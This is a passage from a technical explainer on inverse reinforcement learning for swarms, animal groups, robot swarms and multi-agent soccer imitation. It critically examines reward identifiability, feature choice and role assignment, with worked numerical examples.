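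The learned policy again came close to the expert. As in the flocking experiment, its energy curve was better than those for the single-agent estimate and a hand-made reward.

Šošić and colleagues write that their majority rule always reaches a local energy minimum, where no single flip would lower the total energy. This is true if the atoms update one at a time, but in the experiment they all update at once. *(Biased) Majority Rule Cellular Automata* (2017) cites proofs that simultaneous majority voting on any finite network ends in a fixed state or a cycle between two states. *The Two-Dimensional Majority Rule is P-Complete* (2026) restates the result for finite symmetric threshold networks.

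Such a cycle occurs when the edges of the grid wrap around and up and down spins form alternating stripes, each two rows wide. Every atom then has 15 neighbours with the opposite spin, so all of them flip, and the stripes swap places forever. If only one atom had flipped, it would have disagreed with 9 neighbours instead of 15. A random start is very unlikely to produce this pattern, and the program only has to imitate the expert, so the exception hardly affects the experiment.

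A more important limitation is that the researchers gave the agents exactly the information that the expert rules use. An atom's count of disagreeing neighbours is enough to work out the expert's action. A Vicsek particle's misalignment is the expert's turn, apart from the random error, although the learning agents had to round this angle and could turn at most 60 degrees at once. Neither experiment tested what happens when researchers are wrong about what the agents perceive.

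### Which other rewards would fit?

Neither model has a true reward to compare with the learned one, so Šošić and colleagues judged the results partly by whether they looked sensible. A reward for alignment is a sensible explanation of particles that align. The paper's Proposition 2 makes it possible to ask which other rewards would explain the same behaviour.

The proposition extends the condition from *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* to swarms. Take one agent, and let the vector $R$ list its reward in every possible state of the swarm. The matrix $P_\pi$ contains the transition probabilities when all agents follow the policy $\pi$, and $P_a$ contains those when this agent takes action $a$ instead. The matrix $P_o$ has a row for each observation, which gives the probability of every swarm state when the agent observes it. The policy is optimal with respect to the local value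 exactly when, for every action $a$,

$$P_o(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \geq 0$$

As in the single-agent condition, the expression after $P_o$ measures the policy's advantage over the alternative action in each state. The new matrix, $P_o$, averages this advantage over all the swarm states the agent might be in.

For an agent that could see the whole swarm, there would be nothing to average. The advantage would have to be non-negative in every swarm state separately:

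$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \geq 0$$

Every reward that satisfies the full-information condition also satisfies the local one, because an average of non-negative numbers cannot be negative. The converse does not hold. Suppose a bird sees that it is 10 degrees off. In three quarters of the swarm states that look like this to the bird, turning is worth 2 more than flying straight on, but in the remaining quarter it is worth 4 less. Turning is worth 0.5 more on average, so the reward satisfies the local condition but not the full-information one. Limited sight therefore tends to enlarge the feasible reward set.

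Šošić and colleagues' paper states the condition for full information without the matrix inverse. This must be a misprint, because their proof uses the inverse to calculate the values, and the local condition would not follow without it. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* and lecture slides from Brown University (2024) both include the inverse in the single-agent version. The inverse equals $I + \gamma P_\pi + \gamma^2 P_\pi^2 + \cdots$, which adds up present and future rewards. Without it, the expression would be $R - \gamma P_\pi R$, which subtracts the next reward instead of adding it.

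A swarm of three spins, each connected to both of the others, is small enough to check by hand. A spin observes 0, 1 or 2 disagreeing neighbours and receives the reward $r_0$, $r_1$ or $r_2$. The rule is that a spin flips only when it observes 2. If all three agree, none flips. If one differs from the other two, it observes 2 and flips, while the others observe 1 and do not flip, so all three agree at the next step. The table shows what a spin will observe next if it follows the rule or departs from it once.

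| Observation now | Action under the rule | Next observation under the rule | Next observation after departing from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Keep | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | Keep | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | Flip | 0 | 2 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, a spin that observes 0 and follows the rule has the value $r_0/(1 - 0.9) = 10r_0$. At 2 it has the value $r_2 + 0.9 \times 10r_0 = r_2 + 9r_0$. In every row, the rule is optimal if the first value is at least as large as the second:

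$$10r_0 \geq r_2 + 9r_0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad r_0 \geq r_2$$

The reward $r_1$ can be any number, because a spin acting alone can only bring itself to 0 or 2. This would be true even if each spin could see the exact state of all three. With rewards of $(1, 100, 0)$, for example, the rule is still an equilibrium, although three spins that start out divided would receive an average of about 67 per step if they never flipped.

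IRL must still assign a value to $r_1$. Suppose the spins start at random and the only comparison policy so far is to toss a coin at every step. The expert's feature expectations for the three observations are $(9.25, 0.5, 0.25)$, and the coin-tossing policy's are $(2.5, 5, 2.5)$. The max-margin update then sets the rewards to about $0.80$, $-0.53$ and $-0.27$. A single disagreement gets the lowest reward only because it occurs half the time when spins flip at random.

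The same effect may help explain why the reward learned for the full Ising model was roughly neutral for atoms with very many disagreeing neighbours. Šošić and colleagues consider this reasonable because the neighbours of such an atom mostly agree with one another. But in a random grid, fewer than one atom in a thousand has 20 or more disagreeing neighbours. If neither the expert nor the rival policies produce many such atoms, the max-margin update will leave their reward close to zero, whatever explains the expert's behaviour.

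These arbitrary values matter when the surroundings change. Suppose one of the three spins gets stuck pointing down while the other two point up, so that each of the two observes one disagreement. If both follow the rule, they keep their spins and receive $r_1$ forever. If one flips, it receives $r_1$ once more. The other then observes two disagreements and flips as well, and both receive $r_0$ from then on. Flipping is better exactly when $r_0 > r_1$, which we can't determine from any recording of three working spins.

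A common argument for IRL, repeated in The Gradient, is that a reward function is a more transferable description of a task than a policy. Šošić and colleagues did not test this in their swarm experiments. They did not try the learned rewards in a changed environment or compare their method with behaviour cloning, which might have recovered such simple rules directly.

### Alignment or company?

Some rival explanations lie outside the set of rewards the program can search. Durve, Peruani and Celani (2019), in *Learning to flock through reinforcement*, trained agents that observed nearly the same angle as those in the swarm experiment and also chose how far to turn. But their reward was different. An agent received a penalty of 1 whenever the number of neighbours within its range fell, and no penalty otherwise.

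Durve and colleagues first placed one learner among 200 agents that already followed a version of the Vicsek rule. As it learned, the share of steps on which it lost neighbours fell from about half to about a tenth. It learned the same rule as the others, although it received no reward for imitating them. Groups in which every agent learned from scratch also arrived at this rule. With finer divisions of the angles, they avoided losing neighbours about 97 per cent of the time.

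Given recordings of these agents, Šošić and colleagues' program would presumably infer a reward for alignment. It could not infer the agents' actual cost function, which penalises the loss of a neighbour, because its 36 weights depend only on misalignment. Unlike the actual cost function, a reward for alignment would not penalise a particle for leaving the flock. A particle on its own would receive the reward for perfect alignment at every step, because the local average would include only itself.

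This difference is easy to miss in the simulated square because particles that leave on one side come back on the other. Brambati, Celani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to flock in open space by avoiding collisions and staying together* that flocks in the original Vicsek model quickly break apart in open space. They trained agents to choose how much to match their neighbours' headings and how much to move towards the neighbours' centre. The penalty depended only on an agent's average distance to its neighbours, and was lowest at a distance of 1. Although the penalty did not depend on headings, 100 agents formed a compact flock with an order parameter of about 0.95.

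When Brambati and colleagues penalised only large distances, the agents mostly moved towards one another and formed a disordered swarm. Observed behaviour can therefore help distinguish between rewards, if the observer has included distance among the features. But a flock's alignment does not show that its members are rewarded for aligning.

### A hidden controller

Šošić and colleagues also question their method's assumption that a policy based on local information can produce the recorded behaviour. The assumption holds by construction for both simulated experts, but in another swarm, a central controller that knows the state of the whole system might be instructing every agent.

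A central controller could be impossible to detect from a swarm's trajectories. If a computer on the ground calculated the average heading of each drone's neighbours and radioed it to that drone, the trajectories could be the same as in the Vicsek model. The learned policy would still work well, but it would be wrong to conclude that each drone was responding to what it could see.

A controller that uses global information can do things that no local policy can copy. If 5,100 atoms in the Ising grid point up and 4,900 point down, such a controller can flip all the down atoms and bring the energy to zero in one step. Atoms deep inside a patch of down spins and atoms deep inside a patch of up spins both have no disagreeing neighbours, yet the controller flips only the down atoms. A policy based on the number of disagreeing neighbours has to treat both kinds of atom alike, whatever local reward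 is chosen.

Proposition 2 takes a local policy as given and characterises the rewards that would make it optimal, so it does not show whether a local policy is adequate. Šošić and colleagues leave open when local information is enough to reproduce a swarm's behaviour and, when it is not, how close a swarm can come to a centralised solution by optimising local values.

An observer could look for signs of a central controller by checking whether agents act differently after the same observation. In the Ising model, where the expert makes no random errors, a single case would rule out any fixed rule based only on the current number of disagreeing neighbours. In the Vicsek model, random errors cause such differences all the time, so a weak central signal could be mistaken for noise. Even a clear case would not prove there is a controller, since the agents might have memory or see further than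 the researchers assume.

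## What has the approach shown about real animals and robot swarms?

Šošić and colleagues could compare their learned swarms with rules they had programmed themselves, but nobody has such rules for pigeons or guppies. Researchers who study real groups have to guess which features matter to an animal, and they can check an inferred reward only indirectly, for example by testing whether it predicts movements left out of the training data.

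### Fish with a common reward

Schafer, Wikle and Hooten (2020), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Collective Animal Movement*, studied how captive guppies trade off staying with the group against swimming to shelter. As in the swarMDP, all individuals have the same reward function, which the researchers express as costs.

Their model starts from passive dynamics, the probabilities $\bar{p}_{ij}$ with which a fish would move from state $i$ to state $j$ if it had no preferences. A fish can make good states more likely, but it pays a price that rises as its movements depart further from the passive dynamics. The best compromise is to move to state $j$ with probability

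$$p^*(j \mid i) = \frac{\bar{p}_{ij}\, e^{-\gamma v_j}}{\sum_k \bar{p}_{ik}\, e^{-\gamma v_k}}$$

Here $v_j$ is the cost-to-go, the total cost the fish can expect from state $j$ onwards. The program estimates these values from how often the fish made each move, so it doesn't have to solve a reinforcement learning problem for every guess at the costs. It returns a probability distribution over costs instead of a single answer.

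Schafer and colleagues conclude that the guppies valued moving as a group more than moving towards shelter. They also tested the method on particles whose costs they knew, which the original Vicsek experiment had not done. A particle's cost was zero when it was aligned with its neighbours and up to 5 when it was not. The method recovered these costs, so it works for agents that choose as the model assumes.

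Guppies may not choose that way. Suppose that a fish joins the group three times as often as it heads for shelter. If the passive dynamics make both moves equally likely, the formula makes $\gamma v$ higher for shelter by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, which implies that the fish prefers company. But if a fish without preferences would join the group four times as often, perhaps because the group fills most of the tank, the same recording implies that the fish prefers shelter.

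The assumption of a common reward can also hide differences between fish, because the program adds up all their moves before it estimates the costs. If three quarters of the moves are towards the group, each fish might move that way three quarters of the time, or half of the fish might always do so while the other half are indifferent.

Simulated fish avoid some of these difficulties, but they can't show what real fish want. *Discovering Individual Rewards in Collective Behavior through Inverse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wälchli, Weber and Koumoutsakos, 2023) used a standard model of schooling. Each swimmer turns away from very close neighbours, aligns with those at a middle distance and moves towards those farther off. The researchers adjusted these distances until 25 swimmers milled, or circled a common centre. They kept 50 recordings in which rotation, measured from 0 to 1, averaged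 more than 0.8.

Each learning swimmer observed the distances and directions of its seven nearest neighbours. A neural network computed the reward from these observations and the swimmer's action. The program adjusted the network to give recorded movements higher rewards than the learning swimmers' own attempts. After about a million steps of practice, the learning swimmers milled as strongly as the recorded ones.

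Wälchli and colleagues examined the reward by turning individual swimmers to face other directions. This changed the reward little while the group was disordered and most once it was milling, when rewards were also highest. They conclude that the swimmers converge to their "preferred configuration". But the recorded swimmers only followed rules about neighbours, and the researchers had selected recordings that showed milling. A network trained to give those recordings high scores would give milling high scores whether or not the swimmers preferred it.

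The same study shows that a high score under the learned reward does not guarantee a high score under the true one. In a test with a simulated walking robot, the learned policy earned the maximum possible total under the learned reward, but only 65 per cent of the original policy's total under the true reward.

*Inverse reinforcement learning for objective discovery in collective behavior of artificial swimmers* (2025) describes a more informative test, because the recorded swimmers did have an objective. Four swimmers that had been trained to swim efficiently moved through a simulated viscous fluid. The researchers inferred a reward from their movements and interpreted it with symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that approximates the output of a neural network. This can show whether the method finds the objective the swimmers were trained on, but not whether real fish swim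 together to save energy, since all the recordings came from the simulation.

### Pigeons that lead and pigeons that follow

Nagy and colleagues recorded flocks of up to ten homing pigeons with GPS devices and reported that some birds lead while others follow. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Bird Flocking Behavior* (Pinsler, Maag and colleagues, 2018) used these recordings and gave each bird its own reward function.

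Each reward is a weighted sum of features, such as staying close to other birds, avoiding crowding, heading the same way and accelerating as little as possible. Some rewards also favour flying at the front and on the left of the flock, where Nagy and colleagues had often found the leaders. Pinsler and colleagues estimated the weights with maximum entropy IRL, which assumes that flight paths become exponentially more likely as their reward increases. Their version of the method assumes only that a recorded path earns more reward than small variations of it, not that it is the best path possible.

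They trained a model of one pigeon on 150 time steps (30 seconds) of a homing flight with nine birds and tested it on the next 150. With features for every other bird and for the flock's average, the position error was 0.14 in training and 0.29 in testing. With a simpler set of features, based mainly on the flock's average, the error was 0.39 in both. The first set predicted better, but its error roughly doubled on new data, which suggests that the model had partly overfitted to the first 30 seconds.

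Pinsler and colleagues doubt that real birds respond to the average of the flock, but the simpler reward based on that average was enough to keep a simulated pigeon with the others. A reward can therefore produce flocking without describing what pigeons respond to.

In this test the other eight birds were recordings, so they could not react to the simulated one. The researchers then learned a reward for each bird and simulated all the birds at once, and the flock stayed together. They also used a reward learned from a homing flight to produce what they call a sensible policy for a free flight. This is some evidence that the reward transfers to another kind of flight, although they do not report the policy's error.

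Pinsler and colleagues inferred which pigeons followed which from how much weight each pigeon's reward gave to every other pigeon. They counted one bird as a follower of another if its weight on that bird was more than one standard deviation above the flock's mean. About 16 per cent of normally distributed random weights would pass this test, so chance alone would produce around 11 of the 72 possible links among nine birds.

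Some feature sets produced circular hierarchies, in which a bird indirectly followed itself. Features for flying at the front and on the left gave more plausible results, but the researchers had chosen those features because leaders tend to fly there. They found no hierarchy that stayed the same from flight to flight.

Islam (2026), in *Learning swarm behaviour from a flock of homing pigeons using inverse optimal control*, takes the hierarchy from Nagy and colleagues as given. Pigeon A leads the flock, pigeon M follows A with a delay of 0.2 seconds, and birds further back follow other followers. Inverse optimal control is control engineering's counterpart to IRL and infers costs instead of rewards. Pigeon M's cost at time $t$ is

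$$\sum_{k=1}^{3}\left[q_k\left(x_k^{A}(t-0.2) - x_k^{M}(t)\right)^2 + u_k\left(\dot{x}_k^{A}(t-0.2) - \dot{x}_k^{M}(t)\right)^2 + r_k\left(\ddot{x}_k^{M}(t)\right)^2\right]$$

where $k$ runs over the three directions in space. The weights $q_k$ penalise differences in position, $u_k$ differences in velocity and $r_k$ the follower's own acceleration. The program looks for the weights that bring the recorded flight closest to meeting the mathematical conditions for an optimal path. To set the scale, Islam fixes the weight on vertical acceleration at 1.

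Over four free flights, pigeon M's weights were zero for position, between 3.7 and 5.2 for velocity, and about 39 for horizontal acceleration. Islam suggests that followers match their leader's velocity instead of its exact path, and that they may be saving energy.

However, the comparison between velocity and acceleration depends on the units. If the weights refer to time in seconds, the weight on velocity in one horizontal direction is about an eighth of that on acceleration, but in minutes the same cost function would have a weight on velocity several hundred times larger than the one on acceleration. The low weight on vertical acceleration may also come from GPS errors, which were much larger for height than for horizontal position and can look like vertical accelerations that carry little penalty.

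If the zero weight for position were correct, a follower that had fallen 50 metres behind would match its leader's velocity and never close the gap. Like a reward for alignment alone, this cost function gives birds no reason to stay together.

The estimates also vary a great deal. For pigeon B, the weight on acceleration in one horizontal direction ranged from about 5 on one flight to 279 on another. Islam acknowledges that the analysis did not yield a unique solution and attributes this to the similarity of the flights. More varied flights might narrow the range, but they wouldn't test which birds follow which, because those relationships are built into the model.

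A flock of identical agents can still have leaders and followers, because under one shared policy whichever bird is in front could choose the route while the birds behind match it. Identical agents become a poor model if the same individuals lead wherever they are in the flock. Islam cites research in which certain pigeons tended to lead whatever the navigational context, and in which training did not consistently raise a bird's rank. Those findings suggest lasting differences between birds, which neither set of inferred weights has yet captured reliably.

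### Separate rewards for two mice

Pairs of mice can also develop lasting roles. *MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed a foraging task in which both mice had to go to the same zone to get a reward. As the pairs practised, one mouse became the leader and the other the follower.

MA-UITD (Multi-Agent Unilateral Inverse Temporal Difference Learning) needs only a fixed set of recordings, which matters in animal research because nobody has an accurate simulator of a mouse. It is unilateral in that it compares the movements available to one animal while averaging over what the other might do, because when both move at once, neither can see the other's choice first.

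For each mouse $i$, the program learns how much of every reward feature to expect after the mouse makes movement $a_i$ in state $s$, with later amounts discounted. These totals resemble Abbeel and Ng's feature expectations, but they apply to a particular movement in a particular state. They satisfy

$$\bar{\psi}_i(s, a_i) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(s') + \gamma\, \bar{\psi}_i(s', a_i')\right]$$

where $\Phi(s')$ lists the features of the next state and $a_i'$ is the same mouse's next movement. The expected value of a movement is $\bar{\psi}_i(s, a_i)^\top w_i$, with the weights $w_i$ describing that mouse's preferences.

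Suppose a mouse that goes left typically spends 4 units of time near its partner and 1 in a favourite corner, while a mouse that goes right spends 1 unit near its partner and 3 in the corner. A mouse that usually goes left must value 3 extra units near its partner more than 2 extra units in the corner. Its weight for time near its partner must therefore be more than two thirds of its weight for time in the corner.

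The program learns the expected totals by temporal-difference learning. The update resembles Q-learning's, but it tracks features instead of rewards and uses the mouse's actual next movement rather than the best one available. The program doesn't need a model of the partner because the recording already contains the partner's response. It also adjusts the totals and the weights until the movements a mouse made score higher than movements taken from other moments.

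This procedure assumes that each mouse correctly anticipates how its partner tends to behave. If a follower went left because it wrongly expected the leader to go there, the inferred rewards might wrongly include a preference for the left side. Zhang and colleagues leave the joint inference of beliefs and rewards to future work.

They tested the method on three simulated games with known rewards. When agents chose from a fixed set of moves, the correlation between the inferred and true rewards ranged from 0.56 for an adversary in a pushing game to 0.94 for two agents that had to cover two landmarks. These results were better than those of two earlier methods, including one based on adversarial training. When agents could move continuously, the correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.83.

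In one of the games, players could collect private gems worth 1 each or a joint gem worth 6. With continuous movements, the learned players averaged 3.98 points and the demonstrators 3.34. The learned players therefore did better at the game, but they did not behave in the same way as the demonstrators.

For the mice, Zhang and colleagues allowed the reward to depend only on an animal's own position, its partner's position and the distance between them, because the data would otherwise leave the reward severely underdetermined. In five pairs, the followers' rewards rose sharply at short distances, much more than the leaders' did. The difference was statistically significant at one short distance ($P = 0.026$). In the pair they show in detail, the leader's reward depended mainly on its own position.

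A single reward for both mice would have hidden this contrast, because a shared weight for closeness would probably fall between their separate weights and describe neither animal. Zhang and colleagues interpret the result as a leader that heads for particular places and a follower that wants to stay close to it. But the follower gets no payoff unless it reaches the leader's zone, so it may stay close only for the payoff and not for company. The model adds separate rewards for position and distance, and this sum cannot fully represent a payoff for being in the same zone, so the distance term may have absorbed part of that payoff.

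An experiment could separate the explanations by letting each mouse earn the payoff alone and checking whether the follower still follows. The existing recordings support only the weaker claim that the two animals' movements fit different rewards. Zhang and colleagues look for rewards compatible with the behaviour and do not claim to have found the true ones.

### Robots that carry out a designer's wishes

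Designers of robot swarms usually know what they want the group to achieve but may find it hard to express as a formula. In *Show me what you want*, Gharbi, Kuckling and colleagues (2023) let a designer demonstrate the desired final positions of 20 small wheeled robots instead. Their system, Demo-Cho, infers an objective from five such arrangements using Abbeel and Ng's method. An existing program called Chocolate then assembles control software for that objective from ready-made behaviours. Demo-Cho repeats these two steps 50 times.

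The features depend on how far each robot is from coloured regions on the floor and from its nearest neighbour. The system converts a distance $x$ into $10^{-2x/d}$, where $d$ is the diameter of the arena, so the feature is 1 at a region and 0.1 halfway across the arena. It then sorts the robots by distance, so a weight might apply, for example, to whichever robot is farthest from the black region. This treats the robots as interchangeable, but the objective still depends on the arrangement of the whole swarm and is not a local reward.

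Gharbi and colleagues tested Demo-Cho on four missions: gathering in a home area, gathering at a target quickly, entering a shelter with one open side, and spreading out while avoiding forbidden areas. In simulation, its swarms did about as well as those of two design methods that were given the actual objective. All three methods did worse with physical robots, but Demo-Cho still matched Chocolate, one of the two methods given the objective. Demo-Cho used 50 times as many simulations as either of the other methods.

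The researchers knew the actual objectives, so they could see where the inferred ones differed. In the shelter mission, the largest of the weights on distance to the shelter was for the sixth-farthest robot. The researchers suggest this was because five robots often failed to get inside. In the mission with forbidden areas, the inferred objective rewarded having a robot close to each of those areas, even though the designer wanted robots to stay off them.

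The robots nevertheless spread out satisfactorily in that mission, apart from two outliers. A well-spread swarm will have some robots near every region, which may explain why the system learned this objective. But the feature is largest when a robot is at the region itself, so the same objective could draw robots into forbidden areas in a different arena. Demo-Cho's objective was useful for reproducing the designer's arrangements, but it did not correctly represent what the designer wanted.

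Sometimes an observer can see a swarm but cannot access its controller, for instance because the owner has encrypted it. Agunloye, Ramchurn and Soorati (2024), in *Learning to Imitate Spatial Organization in Multi-robot Systems*, simulated this situation with three drones. They trained the drones to gather, find home positions or keep away from inactive drones, and then tried to reproduce the behaviour from recorded positions alone.

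Their program converts the positions into distances between each drone and everything else in view. It then uses generative adversarial imitation learning, in which a classifier learns to distinguish the copies' behaviour from the experts'. A copy receives a reward when the classifier wrongly classifies its behaviour as an expert's. Each copy has its own classifier and may imitate any of the experts, but all the copies share one policy.

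With 400 demonstrations, these copies came closer to the experts on all three tasks than behaviour cloning or an earlier swarm method did. They did less well from unfamiliar starting positions, especially among inactive drones, which the experts could safely pass. Agunloye and colleagues caution that distances may not be enough to describe more complicated behaviour, and that training a classifier for each of more than 100 robots could take a lot of computation.

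The copies could be useful for testing how a swarm might behave without risking the original robots. But they are weak evidence of the swarm's aims, because the reward measures only how convincing a copy is. If the copies became perfect, the classifier would give the same score to everything they did, so the score could no longer help distinguish a drone trying to join other drones from one heading home or avoiding an obstacle.

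## How does coordinated imitation learning find hidden roles?

Players on a defending soccer team can't all share one policy, as Agunloye and colleagues' copied drones could, because a left defender and a striker respond differently to the same attack. Le and colleagues therefore train a separate policy for each role, but first they have to work out which role each recorded player fills.

### Which player is which?

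Soccer tracking data contain a list of positions for each player, recorded ten times per second. The third list might belong to a left defender in one passage of play and to a striker in the next. This inconsistent order creates the indexing problem. A neural network treats its third input slot the same way every time, so it would be learning about a different kind of player in each passage.

A policy can learn the wrong actions when its training data mixes players with different roles in the same slot. Suppose the left defender steps forward 3 metres when an attack begins, while the striker drops back 3 metres. A policy trained on both with no way to distinguish them would minimise its squared error by standing still. Its data on teammates would also be ambiguous, because a player 5 metres to the right might be a centre back covering the gap or a midfielder passing through.

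Le, Carr and colleagues (2017), in *Data-Driven Ghosting using Deep Imitation Learning*, add "ghosts" to a recorded match to show where the defenders of a typical team would have gone. They estimate how much more data their network would need if the players were listed in no consistent order. Ten outfield players on each side can fill the input slots in $(10!)^2$ different orders, or about 13 trillion, and a network that had to learn each order separately would need that many times more data. It could infer some of the order from where the players stand, but a consistent order makes the task far easier.

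Sorting the players by name would give a consistent order only within one team, and it would waste data. Le and colleagues used 45 games. A policy for a player who appeared in three of them could learn from only those three, while a policy for the left defender can learn from all 45.

Nobody has labelled the roles, and a role such as left defender is hard to define numerically. A player listed as a central defender may spend a whole passage of play in midfield, and players may swap roles halfway through. Le and colleagues therefore let their program discover the roles from the trajectories. The program does not name the roles, so an observer has to look at where role 3, for example, plays to see that it is the left defender.

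The ghosting system assigned roles before training by using players' average positions over a passage of play to match them to ten typical areas of the pitch. Together, these areas resembled a 4-4-2 formation (four defenders, four midfielders and two forwards). Caltech's announcement of the later method says the ghosting work relied on humans to identify positions and formations, but the ghosting paper describes an automatic procedure. The later method's more important change was to revise the roles while training the policies.

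### Roles and policies in one loop

Le and colleagues write $\mathcal{D}$ for the demonstrations and $\mathcal{A}$ for the role assignment, which puts the trajectories from each passage in a fixed order, one for each of $K$ roles. They leave out the goalkeeper, so $K$ is 10 in soccer. The program looks for the policies and the assignment that achieve

$$\min_{\pi,\, \mathcal{A}} \; \left( J_1 + J_2 + \cdots + J_K - \lambda H(\mathcal{A} \mid \mathcal{D}) \right)$$

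Here $\pi$ stands for all the policies together, and $J_k$ is the imitation loss for role $k$, the average distance between its policy's actions and the expert's. In soccer, an action is the position a player moves to next. This average is taken over the states that the policies reach when they act, so a policy has to perform well even after it and the others have made mistakes. In the last term, the entropy $H$ measures how uncertain the role assignment is given the demonstrations, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on this entropy.

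The two halves of the problem depend on each other. The program needs the roles to train the policies, but it also judges the roles by trajectories that the policies produce. Le and colleagues get around this by alternating between them:

1. Use the current role model to match the recorded trajectories to roles.
2. Train each role's policy on the trajectories matched to it.
3. Let all the policies act together, and record the trajectories they produce.
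4. Refit the role model to these new trajectories.
5. Return to step 1, unless the policies have stopped improving on a separate set of recordings.

In step 4, the role model learns from the copies instead of the real players. This fits the objective, which measures everything in the states the policies create, but it can be risky early on, when the copies are poor. Le and colleagues allow starting with the recorded trajectories and gradually replacing them, though they noticed no benefit from this in their main experiment.

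This kind of loop can still settle on a bad combination of role assignments and policies. If the role model begins by confusing the left and right defenders, each policy will learn a blend of the two. The blended trajectories would then do little to help the role model separate the two roles.

### Training ten policies together

Each soccer policy is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that carries information forward from earlier steps. It has two hidden layers of 512 units. In the ghosting system, each network received a list of 399 numbers per frame. For each role on both teams, the list gave the player's position and velocity, and their distances and angles to the ball, the goal and the player whose movement the network had to predict. The roles always appeared in the same order. The program also repeated the data for the three nearest players to help the network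 distinguish marking an opponent from guarding an area.

Le and colleagues call their policies largely decentralised because each one moves a single player. But unlike an agent in a swarMDP, each policy receives information about all its teammates, the opponents and the ball. The centre back's policy can therefore respond to the left back from anywhere on the pitch.

A policy trained only on recorded states would learn to respond to real teammates, but it will have to play alongside copies. Le and colleagues therefore train the policies on states that the copies have helped to create. They divide each sequence into segments of $j$ frames and do the following for each segment:

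1. Every policy predicts where its player will be in the next frame.
2. The program puts all the predicted positions into every policy's state.
3. The policies make their next predictions from these updated states, and continue in this way to the end of the segment.
4. The program compares the predictions with the recorded positions and adjusts all the policies.

The second step, which they call cross-updating, gives policy $k$ the state

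$$\hat{s}_{t,k} = \varphi_k\left([\hat{a}_{t,1}, \dots, \hat{a}_{t,K}, c_t]\right)$$

where $\hat{a}_{t,1}$ to $\hat{a}_{t,K}$ are the positions predicted for all the players, $c_t$ is the context (the opponents and the ball), and $\varphi_k$ arranges this information from the viewpoint of role $k$. If the left back's copy moves a metre too far forward, the centre back's copy will see it there in the next frame.

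The horizon $j$ starts at 1 frame and rises to 10, or one second of play. The policies train on sequences of 50 frames, so each sequence has 50 segments at first and five at the end. Le and colleagues lengthen the horizon gradually because untrained policies quickly drift away from the recording. Their pseudocode does not make clear which positions the players start each segment from, but a short horizon can limit the drift only if they return to their recorded positions each time.

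The ghosting system had an extra stage before joint training, in which it trained each role's policy on its own. Each policy had to cope with its own errors while its teammates followed their recorded paths. Training with recorded teammates can give a policy an inaccurate model of how teammates react, but the system used it only as preparation.

Short horizons also compensate for the lack of an expert who could supply the right move for any state. In a predator-prey game, planning programs could do this, so Le and colleagues used a multi-agent version of DAgger. For soccer, they had to treat the recorded position as correct even after the copies had left the recorded path. Suppose the left back's copy is 2 metres ahead of where the real player was. The real centre back might have moved further across to cover the larger gap, but the program still trains the centre back's copy to go where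 the real one went. Joint training can therefore teach a policy to tolerate its teammates' errors without teaching it how a real player would respond to them.

The opponents and the ball follow the recording even if the copied defenders close off a pass that the attackers made in the match. The method therefore models how defenders depend on one another, but not how attackers would respond to them.

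Le and colleagues' program also has no equilibrium condition like the one in the swarm method. It copies how defenders reacted to one another, whether or not they could have done better.

### A hidden Markov model of roles

To assign roles, the program needs a model of how players in each role move. Le and colleagues use a hidden Markov model, which describes a visible sequence (a player's positions and the context) as the product of a hidden one (the player's roles). Let $x_t$ be what the program sees in frame $t$ and $z_t$ the role at that moment. The probability of the two sequences together is

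$$p(z_{1:T}, x_{1:T}) = p_0(z_1) \prod_{t=2}^{T} P_{z_{t-1}, z_t} \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid z_t)$$

The first factor, $p_0$, gives the probability of each starting role. The transition matrix $P$ gives the probability of moving from one role to another between frames. The last factor describes the likely observations when a player fills a given role. For soccer, Le and colleagues model it as a mixture of Gaussians, a combination of overlapping bell-shaped distributions.

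Without the transition matrix, the program would have to infer roles from each frame separately. *Improved Structural Discovery and Representation Learning of Multi-Agent Data* (2019) takes this simpler approach and represents the positions of all players as a Gaussian mixture with one component for each role. The hidden Markov model adds the assumption that a player's current role helps predict the next one.

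The forward-backward algorithm combines clues from before and after each frame. In this example, a player is either a left or a centre defender and keeps the same role from one observation to the next with probability 0.9. Both roles are equally likely at the start. The likelihoods of three observations are as follows.

| Observation | Likelihood if left | Likelihood if centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
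| 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Based on the second observation alone, the player has a 40 per cent chance of being the left defender. The forward pass adds information from the first observation, which raises the chance to about 65 per cent, and the backward pass adds the third, which raises it to 84 per cent. So the player probably drifted towards the middle for a moment without changing roles. With ten roles and 50 frames there are $10^{50}$ possible role sequences, but the number of operations the algorithm needs is proportional to $10^2 \times 50$, or 5,000.

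This calculation assumes that the program already knows where each role plays and how often players switch. It has to learn these parameters, written $\theta$, from the same data. If it knew every player's role, it could estimate the parameters by counting and averaging. If it knew the parameters, it could calculate the role probabilities. Variational inference deals with both unknowns by choosing a simpler distribution $q(z, \theta) = q(z)q(\theta)$ and adjusting it to maximise

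$$\mathcal{L}(q) = \mathbb{E}_q[\ln p(z, \theta, x)] - \mathbb{E}_q[\ln q(z, \theta)] \leq \ln p(x)$$

This quantity is the evidence lower bound, which can never exceed the log-probability of the data. The gap between them shows how far $q$ is from the distribution that an exact calculation would give, and raising the bound narrows it. The simplification treats roles and parameters as independent but keeps the link between a player's roles in consecutive frames.

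The program alternates here as well. It runs the forward-backward algorithm with the current parameters to update $q(z)$, then uses the resulting role probabilities to update $q(\theta)$. To avoid going through the whole data set each time, it works on small batches and moves the parameters only part of the way:

$$\theta \leftarrow (1 - \rho)\,\theta + \rho\left(\theta_{\text{prior}} + b^\top\, \mathbb{E}_{q(z)}[t(z, x)]\right)$$

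Here $t(z, x)$ contains summary figures such as the number of role switches, $b$ scales the batch up to the size of the full data set, and $\rho$ is the step size. Suppose the current count of switches from left to centre is 20. A batch containing a hundredth of the data has an expected 0.3 switches, which scales up to 30, and the prior adds 1. With a step size of 0.1, the new count is $0.9 \times 20 + 0.1 \times 31 = 21.1$.

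The hidden Markov model handles each player separately, so it can assign two players the same role, such as left defender. The program needs another step to assign exactly one trajectory to each role's policy.

### Matching players to roles

This example has three players, A, B and C, and three roles. The table gives the log-likelihood of each player's trajectory in each role, where a number closer to zero means a better fit.

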